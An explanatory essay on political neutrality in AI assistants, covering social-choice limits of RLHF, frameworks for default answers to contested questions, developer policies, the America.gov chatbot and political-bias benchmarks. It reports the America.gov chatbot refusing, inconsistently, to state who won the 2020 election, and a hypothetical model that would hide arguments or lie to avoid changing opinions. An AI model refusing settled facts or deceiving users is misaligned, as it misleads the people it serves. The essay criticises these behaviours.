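| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Balanced answer | Refusal | Verdict |
| Group 2 | Refusal | Verdict | Balanced answer |
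| Group 3 | Verdict | Balanced answer | Refusal |

Group 2 wants the assistant to stay out of politics, but if it must answer, the group prefers a plain verdict to a balanced answer, which it regards as hedging. Two thirds of the raters prefer the balanced answer to a refusal, two thirds prefer a refusal to a verdict, and two thirds prefer a verdict to the balanced answer. The majority's preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, so whichever response the assistant gives, most raters would prefer a different one.

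No reward model can represent these majorities, because three scores cannot each be higher than the next in a circle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that such cycles are the only obstacle, and that with at least three raters a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. However, they assume that rankings vary randomly, with every ordering having some chance, and real raters may agree far more than this assumption implies. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in real data, in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known test of language models, but the voters were measures such as accuracy and speed, not people.

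In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align an assistant while respecting democratic norms. Mishra also cites Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide some private matter. From this, Mishra infers that no democratically trained assistant can respect every user's private preferences. Mishra's example does not show the conflict, because one of the three answers satisfies both requirements under the rankings given. Sen's theorem also concerns a single choice for everybody, whereas an assistant can answer two users differently.

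Conitzer and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from Arrow, that a designer should relax the last condition and then choose among the many rules this allows. That choice can determine the winner. In their example, 23 voters rank options A, B and C, and three reasonable rules pick different winners from the same votes. C wins if each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. A wins if the option with the fewest first choices is eliminated and its votes transfer. B wins under a rule that ignores the narrowest victory in a majority cycle.

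*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) argues that results about voting need adjustment before they apply to RLHF, because training an assistant differs from holding an election. For example, an election has a short list of candidates, while an assistant can produce a practically unlimited range of answers, many of them similar. Arrow's theorem therefore gives us more reason to ask which rule a developer used than to conclude that no acceptable rule exists.

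### The voting rule inside standard training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that standard RLHF already applies a voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and predicts that a rater will prefer y to another answer z with probability

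1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

Training adjusts the scores r(y) until each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average observed chance, which is its Borda score. The predicted average rises with r(y), so answers with higher Borda scores must have higher r(y).

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate adjustable score for every answer. In practice, one set of parameters determines all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Many developers also replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Under the same idealised conditions, this changes the voting rule to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

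*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which these two rules disagree. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third, while two rank red first, green second and blue third. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, red beats blue 7 to 6. Copeland instead picks blue, because three of the five people prefer it to both red and green. A step that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore change which answer an assistant learns to give.

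Without green, blue would also win under Borda, so Borda breaks Arrow's last condition. Green comes directly below red in every ranking, as a slightly worse paraphrase of red would. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the training data can affect the scores, regardless of what raters think of the substance.

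Borda also favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. On a contested question, the winner is often a compromise or something bland. Many users would call such an answer neutral, but the voting rule helped select it, and a preference for compromise is itself open to dispute. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that training methods of this kind "are not value-neutral optimization procedures". That is right about their effects on different kinds of answer, but Borda does treat raters equally, since swapping two people's votes changes nothing. A developer could truthfully claim to have counted every rater equally without claiming that the method was neutral between compromise answers and divisive ones.

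### Ways round Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers the benefit of an answer by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average benefit rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of users would vote for an answer that leaves the grants out. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model, standard training even gives less weight to people who strongly favour one answer.

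If raters gave numerical scores instead, a developer could train on the average, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary least-squares regression would recover it. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) also gives an example where the Borda winner is not the option with the highest total benefit. But averaging assumes that one person's 7 means as much as another's, and that people report honestly. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The third can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median stays at 6 whatever the third rater reports, so using it removes the reason to exaggerate. In the Pell Grant case, however, the median would again favor the answer the 80% prefer.

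Arrow's theorem also requires a rule to work for every combination of rankings, but some combinations may never occur. Majority cycles are impossible if everyone places a refusal, a balanced answer and a verdict in that order on a line, according to how far the assistant commits itself, and likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. Group 2 is the exception in the table, because its members prefer both extremes to the balanced answer. If they ranked the balanced answer second instead, it would beat each of the others by two to one. This solution fails when some raters, such as people who dislike hedging, don't judge answers along the same scale as everyone else.

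*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) restricts preferences in another way, by assuming that the value each person places on an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features. It then offers training methods that limit the harm to any individual or group. If people care about something the features leave out, the limits may not protect them.

A developer could also let the assistant vary its answers. A maximal lottery picks answers at random, with probabilities set so that, on average, no alternative would win a majority against it. For the three groups in the table, it gives each answer a third of the time. This approach assumes that people will accept different answers to the same question. It also doesn't help a minority when one answer beats all the others, because the lottery then always picks that answer.

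If raters cannot agree on one assistant, they could have several. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up and go to different restaurants. Mishra also recommends models aligned with particular groups, and Halpern and colleagues describe methods that adapt a shared model to each user. These approaches assume that people mainly care about the answers they receive. Someone who objects to what an assistant tells other voters about abortion will not be satisfied by getting a different version for their own use. Separate assistants may also divide people further, and personalised ones may reinforce what their users already believe. A government that wants one system for all its citizens cannot use this solution. A commercial developer can, but still has to decide what the assistant does for someone who has not chosen a version.

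## Choosing a default for contested questions

When someone who has never changed an assistant's settings asks it, "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", the assistant follows its default, so the developer needs to have chosen a good one. Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible, but they describe eight techniques for approximating it. They compare the techniques by five traits: utility (the user gets helpful information), safety (the technique avoids harm to the user and others), clarity (the result is transparent and easy to interpret), fairness (all viewpoints are treated impartially), and user agency (the user is free to get the information they choose).

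### Eight techniques applied to one question

The table applies each technique to the tax question. The ratings come from Fisher and colleagues.

| Technique | What the user receives | Utility | Safety | Clarity | Fairness | User agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the assistant will not answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as the current top rate of tax | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
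| Reasonable pluralism | The arguments of every reasonable side | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | An answer that takes a side, with a label that admits it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer that every other user gets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own politics | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
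| System transparency | An answer from an assistant with published leanings | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A refusal doesn't argue for either side, but someone who wanted to understand the debate before voting learns nothing from it. Uneven refusals also favour one side. An assistant that will make the case for higher taxes but not the case against them is biased, even if each refusal looks neutral on its own.

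Avoidance gives the user some information, but it can favour the status quo, because some readers will take a bare statement of the current tax rate as approval of it. Fisher and colleagues define an avoidant answer as one whose meaning differs from that of a direct answer by more than a chosen amount. The definition sets no upper limit on the difference, so an irrelevant reply would also count.

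Reasonable pluralism gives the user the most information, but it favours whichever views the answer includes. An answer with one paragraph for higher taxes and one against leaves out the views of people who would tax land instead of income and people who think all taxation is theft. Adding these views makes the answer longer and harder to follow.

With output transparency, the answer favours the side the model leans towards and carries a label meant to offset the bias. The label may not work, since Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models still influenced the political decisions of people who knew about the bias. The same finding counts against system transparency, where the developer documents the assistant's general leanings but leaves individual answers unlabelled.

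Uniform neutrality requires an assistant to give everyone the same answer to the same question. Existing models do not always do this. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes research by Emillie de Keulenaar, who asked language models which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. The answer depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Uniform neutrality has the best ratings in the table, but an assistant that gave everyone the same speech in favour of higher taxes would satisfy it, so it has to be combined with a technique that governs the answer's content. Uniform neutrality also rules out personal advice, such as which candidate's tax plan best fits the user's views.

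Reflective neutrality does the opposite. A user who supports higher taxes gets an answer that favours raising them, and an opponent gets one that doesn't, which strengthens each user's existing opinion. An assistant cannot meet both definitions if its users disagree, so two developers could follow opposite policies and both call their assistants neutral.

Neutrality through diversity is a property of the whole market, so no single developer can adopt it as a default. It also favours views whose supporters can afford to build an assistant. Fisher and colleagues measure diversity by the variance of different models' answers, which can be misleading. Suppose answers to the tax question run from −10, strongly against, to 10, strongly in favour. Five models at −3 and five at 3 have a variance of 9, while nine at −2 and one at 10 have a variance of about 13, so the lopsided market counts as more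 diverse.

Every technique in the table is rated as offering either safety or user agency, never both. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, so the pattern is not a theorem like those about fairness criteria. It probably reflects their concern that biased political content can sway people, since a user free to seek out any political argument will meet some biased ones. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same framework, calls for research into which of the techniques users value.

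### False balance and the choice of reasonable views

Giving both sides equal space when the evidence strongly favours one misleads the reader about how strong each case is. This false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", is the main risk of using reasonable pluralism for questions of fact.

A decision tree can help developers match the technique to the question. It first separates requests for information from requests for an opinion. If someone wants information and nobody contests the facts, as with "Where can I vote?", the assistant answers. If someone wants an opinion on a commonly debated topic, such as gun control, the assistant gives an overview of the main views. Some opinion questions, such as who the best president was, have too many answers for a balanced overview. For these, the tree ranks avoidance or partial information above refusal.

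The word "contested" is ambiguous. Fisher and colleagues admit that the tree has trouble with "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people will interpret the tree's questions differently. If "contested" means that politicians argue about the matter, the assistant should present several views. If it means that people who have studied the evidence disagree, this question isn't contested, and the assistant should say that human activity is the main cause. The second reading is better for questions of fact, because the first would let anyone with a large enough audience make the assistant treat a fact as a matter of opinion by denying it.

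The tree also branches on whether a question about a disputed fact is asked in good faith. Fisher and colleagues tested models on conspiracy theories and gave them credit for presenting several viewpoints to people who asked in good faith and for refusing to answer people who did not. Both policies are doubtful. Presenting several viewpoints risks the false balance that Fisher and colleagues warn against, and refusing means that a believer who asks how much longer "they" can keep the secret gets no correction.

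For questions about values, the difficulty is deciding which views are "reasonable", a term that comes from Rawls, who left it vague on purpose. One possible test is how many people hold a view, and another is how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, combines the two by asking for attention in proportion to each view's acceptance and evidential support. But the two can differ, and if 40% of the public and 2% of specialists believe a claim, it is unclear whether the claim should get 40% of the answer or 2%.

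On a pure question of value, there may be little evidence to weigh, so the default would depend mostly on popularity. An assistant that followed this rule in 1800 would have said little in favor of giving women the vote, because few people supported it then.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray would ask people on each side whether an answer is balanced, meaning that it fairly represents their view among others, even if it isn't the answer they wanted. On controversial topics, the assistant should by default choose from the answers that the same percentage of each side approves, and give the one with the highest approval. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and presents it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

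A simpler definition would be that an assistant is neutral if it does not change anyone's opinion. Stray rejects this because a model trained to have no effect on voters would act to keep them from changing their minds, perhaps by hiding good arguments or lying. Under maximum equal approval, an answer may persuade people as long as both sides think it represents them fairly.

Suppose a developer surveys people about four possible answers to the tax question and gets these approval rates.

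| Answer | Supporters of higher taxes | Opponents of higher taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the case for higher taxes | 85% | 15% |
| A remark that the issue is complex | 35% | 35% |
| A short summary of both cases | 60% | 60% |
| A detailed account of both cases | 75% | 62% |

Of the answers that both sides approve of equally, the short summary has the highest approval. Yet both sides think the detailed account represents them better, and only the requirement of equal percentages rules it out. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which favours the detailed account because at least 62% of each side approve of it. The later definition by Stray and colleagues, which uses the Pareto frontier, also selects the detailed account. A developer who requires equal percentages has to accept that the rule will sometimes select an answer that both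 sides approve of less.

Someone must also decide who the sides are. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. Each group counts equally, so a view held by 10% of the public has as much influence on the answer as one held by 90%. That protects minorities, but it also rewards anyone who can make a fringe group look significant, for example by planting material in a model's training data.

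Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and collected three answers: no, possibly, and a set of arguments on both sides. He thinks the third is probably the right default, though he did not survey anyone about it. He also suggests that the best possible answer to such a divisive question might get only 20% approval from each side, because partisans tend to see even careful coverage as biased. A developer could then truthfully claim equal approval while four fifths of each side felt misrepresented.

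The most serious difficulty concerns facts. Stray expects the winning answer to be rigorous if people on both sides value accuracy, since they would not approve of an answer that left out important evidence. But if most of one side believes that an election was stolen and will approve only of answers that treat the result as uncertain, seeking equal approval would push the assistant towards false balance. Stray faces a similar tension with the flat-earth theory. He would not include it in every answer, but if the user believes it, he would include the best arguments for it in the hope that the better arguments win. His definition is more convincing as a standard for presenting disputes about values than as a way to decide what is true.

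Stray thinks AI systems neither can nor should be free of values, and he bases maximum equal approval on the value of equal respect for people who hold opposing opinions. A developer who adopts this method can therefore claim neutrality between the groups in the survey, but not between all values.

### What developers say their defaults are

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that ChatGPT should be "objective by default" and, on political and cultural topics, should aim to help users explore multiple perspectives instead of offering a single answer. Users can change the tone and style of the answers, but these settings "don't change the facts".

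"Objective" is a vague standard for choosing a default. Stray points out that an answer can contain only true statements and still mislead through what it omits or emphasises. OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior", is more specific. Its October 2025 edition sets a different default for each type of question. For factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance. But if someone asks whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly say that slavery is wrong.

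The tax question is one of the Model Spec's examples. The approved answer is that higher taxes on the wealthy could pay for public services and some people think them fairer, but they might discourage investment or drive wealth abroad. It doesn't give a verdict. In another example, the assistant tosses an imaginary coin when a user insists that it pick a side in a debate.

These rules leave much to judgement. The exception for slavery covers "fundamental human rights violations", but many opponents of abortion consider abortion such a violation, and many supporters of abortion rights say the same of banning it. Treating abortion as an ordinary moral question therefore rejects both claims. The Model Spec also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing perspective, which requires someone to decide which perspectives are valid. OpenAI has since revised the document. According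 to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 edition clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

In the table, Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as fair, but OpenAI's Model Spec lists refusing to engage with controversial topics among the ways an assistant could steer its users. Both can be right, because a refusal treats the two sides alike in a single conversation, while a pattern of refusals can determine which subjects people hear about.

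Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a similar default for the company's assistant. Claude should stay factually accurate, avoid unsolicited political opinions and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent multiple perspectives. If asked, it should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in words that their supporters would recognise. Anthropic includes these aims in the instructions Claude receives before each conversation on Anthropic's platform. In training, it also rewards Claude for answers that fit a set of written character traits.

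Some of these aims can conflict. Under one trait, nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal from its answers, but accurate answers may make it look partisan if the evidence favours one side. Under another, Claude should not produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising, but a user who asks for the best case for a wealth tax could post it as an advertisement. Anthropic says it regularly revises the traits, and the published examples do not specify which should take priority.

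Both companies let other businesses change the default. Anthropic's standards apply on its own platforms, but customers who build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. OpenAI allows developers and users to customise the assistant's viewpoint, though not in ways that would introduce bias into ChatGPT itself. A model that is even-handed by default may therefore not be even-handed in a product that someone else has built with it.

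### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find federal information and services. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Journalists soon noticed that it contradicted President Trump. Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the chatbot found no official evidence that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. It also said that recent warming was largely due to human emissions and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

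The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot said that it could not answer "political questions", and it said the same when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The next morning, Lotz asked who had won, and the chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results" (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). When a colleague in Arkansas asked the same question, it said that Biden had won. By the time the article came out that day, the chatbot was answering Lotz again.

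Nobody outside the government knows why this happened. Experts told Lotz that they couldn't identify the cause without knowing how the site was configured, although Weissert's report was published under a headline blaming the White House. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested some innocent explanations. Election questions might be close to the model's limit for what is too political, so whether it answers could be down to chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle them differently, or the site might be reusing stored answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that it could be chance but said the guardrails could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

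The chatbot did not refuse every question that might embarrass the president. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on 30 September it still rejected his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. That is some evidence against a deliberate effort to protect him, but it also makes the refusals harder to defend. A government could reasonably limit a chatbot to questions about passports and benefits, and refusing to discuss elections would be neutral relative to that aim if the limit were applied consistently. This chatbot was not following such a rule, since it corrected a false claim about inflation but would not do the same for an election.

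Whatever the cause, refusing to answer was the wrong default here. The question of who won the 2020 election is politically sensitive, but it has a settled answer. Calling the result "political commentary" treats a fact as an opinion because of its topic, which benefits people who deny it. The chatbot also failed the standard of uniform neutrality, since people who asked the same question got different answers, though perhaps only by chance.

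The early answers had a weakness too. According to Weissert, the site says it draws on "official government sources". The chatbot was right about the climate because federal climate pages were right. By rewriting those pages, an administration could change the chatbot's answers without modifying the chatbot.

### A procedure for choosing a default

A developer can avoid the mistake on America.gov by choosing the default by type of question, regardless of topic. Many questions have to be divided first because they combine several types. For example, whether to raise taxes on the wealthy depends on what they pay now, how they would respond to a higher rate, and how much equality matters compared with growth.

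1. **Settled fact.** If people who have examined the evidence agree, the assistant should state the answer and its source, even if politicians dispute it. It can mention that many people believe otherwise without suggesting that their view has equal support. What the wealthy pay now belongs here, as does the 2020 election result.

2. **Disputed fact.** If informed people still disagree, as they might about how far a higher tax would reduce investment, the assistant should give the range of findings and explain the disagreement. The space for each view should depend on the evidence for it, not on its popularity. When it is unclear whether a fact is settled, the developer should rely on sources chosen in advance, and preferably not only on sources controlled by a party to the dispute.

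3. **Disputed value.** The assistant should present the main positions in terms their supporters would accept, and leave the verdict to the user. The developer needs a written rule for which positions to include and a list of exceptions, such as slavery. A survey like Stray's can then check whether each side feels fairly represented.

4. **Request to argue one side.** The assistant should write the argument, keep its facts accurate and make clear that it is one-sided. If the developer forbids some uses, such as campaign advertising, the ban should apply equally to both sides. An assistant that will write a speech for a wealth tax should be as willing to write one against it, and should put as much effort into it.

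## Testing an assistant that is said to be neutral

A developer that has chosen a default still has to test whether its assistant follows it. The main tests all give a model political requests and grade its answers, but they measure different things, so an assistant can do well on one and badly on another. OpenAI compares each answer with a standard of objectivity, while Anthropic compares the answers to two opposing requests. The Washington Post counted how many answers gave both sides, and a team of political scientists asked ordinary Americans which way the answers leaned.

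### OpenAI's test of single answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company took most of the topics from American party platforms and cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions: a neutral one, plus a mildly slanted one and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

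One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the assistant's own
- emphasising one side when several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing to discuss a political question without a valid reason

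The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among OpenAI's older models, o3 and GPT-4o scored worst, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias appeared mostly in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions increased it more than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity its Model Spec calls for, and used them to develop the grading instructions. The test therefore measures how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity. Leaving out a view counts as bias only if the view is "legitimate", and a refusal counts only if the Model Spec does not justify it. Someone who disagrees with OpenAI about which views are legitimate has little reason to accept a low bias score as evidence of neutrality.

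The overall score also doesn't show which side an assistant's lapses favour, so an assistant whose lapses all favour liberals could get the same 0.1 as one whose lapses favour each side equally. OpenAI partly makes up for this by reporting results for each slant of question, but the charged questions on immigration differ in more than slant. The liberal one condemns an existing policy, while the conservative one proposes sending in the military. The stronger pull of liberal questions could be partly due to how OpenAI wrote them.

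OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 is political, 0.01% of all responses is 10% of the political ones.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests a model by giving it two versions of the same request from opposing sides, such as one about the Democrats' healthcare policies and one about the Republicans'. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. A Claude model then grades the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether the two answers in a pair are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The other two are how often answers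 acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the tested model refuses.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, which Anthropic corrected from an initial 28%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5.

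Anthropic tested its own models with the standing instructions Claude has when users talk to it, which tell it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic warns that such instructions can noticeably affect the results, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to this difference in set-up.

Later Claude models do well even without those instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to convince the user of something.

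A score of 98.3% leaves about 23 failures in 1,350 pairs, and it matters how they are spread across topics. With nine pairs per topic, a model could fail every pair on abortion and every pair on immigration and still score 98.7%. Anthropic also gives every topic equal weight, though people ask about some far more than others. An assistant that is even-handed on 140 topics and never on the other ten would score 93%. If those ten topics make up 60% of the political questions people ask, the assistant is even-handed on only 40% of those questions.

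This test assumes that neutrality means symmetry, which is a value judgement. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a version of the grading instructions, under which a pair passes if the assistant helps both sides or declines both. An assistant that refused every political request would be perfectly even-handed by this rule, so the refusal rate has to appear beside the score. The figure for opposing perspectives also has to be reported separately for each side, because a single percentage would not show a difference between them. When Amayuelas and colleagues graded each side separately, all 11 models they tested hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it.

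### What outside testers found

In June 2026, The Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and gave both sides in the other 93%. Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers, so its developer's intentions are a poor guide to how it answers.

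These percentages are based on 30 questions per model, so Claude and Grok differ by a single answer. The Post also told the models to use no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. The limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, since Gemini nearly always included both sides.

The Post's measure treats a two-sided answer as the balanced one, whatever the question. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Many conservatives would reject that argument, so it is doubtful that leaving it out shows a left-wing bias. The Decoder similarly objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

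Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and two colleagues at Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked people to compare the slant of anonymous answers from different models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Readers rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.

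Complaints from Republicans alone would have been weak evidence of a slant, but Democrats saw it too, and they had no partisan reason to see one towards their own side. The study also found that a short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. Readers' perceptions are less reliable on questions of fact. Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that readers might see bias in the tone of an assistant that offers only facts.

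Other testers force the model to choose. Brookings, a Washington research institute, gave seven chatbots political quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown, and then to explain. The group objected to OpenAI's finding that bias appears mostly under charged questions, because it considered its own questions entirely neutral.

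The wording may well be neutral, but a one-word answer can't present two sides. Forced choices show which way a model leans when it has to pick, but OpenAI is right that they cover little of what people ordinarily do with an assistant. They are therefore weak evidence about whether an assistant avoids taking sides by default. They still matter for a business that uses a model to sort or score political material, because the model has to pick in that work.

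A tester can also measure whether people's opinions change after they talk to an assistant. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, in which people discussed politics with several models. The models had instructions to include their "own subjective thoughts" but not to persuade anyone. People of all political orientations became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. Such a shift does not by itself prove bias, so a tester would also need to check whether the models left out or distorted anything.

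### Why the tests disagree

The table compares models from the same three companies on three tests. In the third, Amayuelas and colleagues used a Gemini model to apply Anthropic's rubric to 12,318 pairs of answers in 16 languages.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed pairs, English, 2025 | GPT-5: 89% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% |
| Answers with both sides, 2026 | GPT-5.5: 17% | Claude Opus 4.8: 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 93% |
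| Even-handed pairs, 16 languages, 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini: 84% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 81% | Gemini 3 Flash: 99.6% |

Google's models come first in every row, and readers in Westwood's study also found them the most neutral. That is fairly good evidence that Google's models are more balanced than their rivals, even though each test used different versions. The percentages are much less stable, with OpenAI models scoring from 17% to 89% depending on the test.

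In many of its prompts, Anthropic asked the model to argue for one side, while the Post asked open questions. An assistant that writes equally good speeches for and against a wealth tax may still favour the tax when someone asks whether it is a good idea. Both results can be correct because they describe different behaviour, and only the Post's shows what the assistant does when nobody has asked it to take a side.

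OpenAI treats the midpoint as an answer its own staff regard as objective, while Westwood and his colleagues take it from the perceptions of American readers. The two can differ. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Their answers are therefore left of the American public, but they might not seem left-leaning in countries that abolished the death penalty long ago.

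OpenAI and Anthropic both concentrated their tests on American politics, though OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. Researchers in Denmark tested several leading models in February and March 2026 and concluded that chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026). *Poli-Bias* (2026) looks for a bias that questions about Democrats and Republicans would not detect, by comparing how models analyse legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two Qwen models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models.

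Models do most of the grading because there are thousands of answers, too many for people to read, but different models apply the grading instructions differently. When Anthropic regraded answers to 250 prompts with GPT-5, the even-handedness score changed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it, or in which one side's argument was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as failures. How far Llama 4 falls behind the others therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts an evasive answer as helpful.

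Amayuelas and colleagues found the same disagreement with newer models. On 2,419 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2%. The researchers reviewed 12 of the pairs that only Gemini had failed and thought it had applied the rubric as intended in 11. In some of those, the assistant had listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one. A third grader, Cohere's Command-A, rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two graders did. The other two showed almost no bias towards themselves, so if a developer uses its own model as the grader, that is a reason to check the results but not to dismiss them.

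Rates of agreement between graders can also mislead, because most pairs pass and graders will often agree by chance. On the sample that Anthropic regraded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.28 for Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini.

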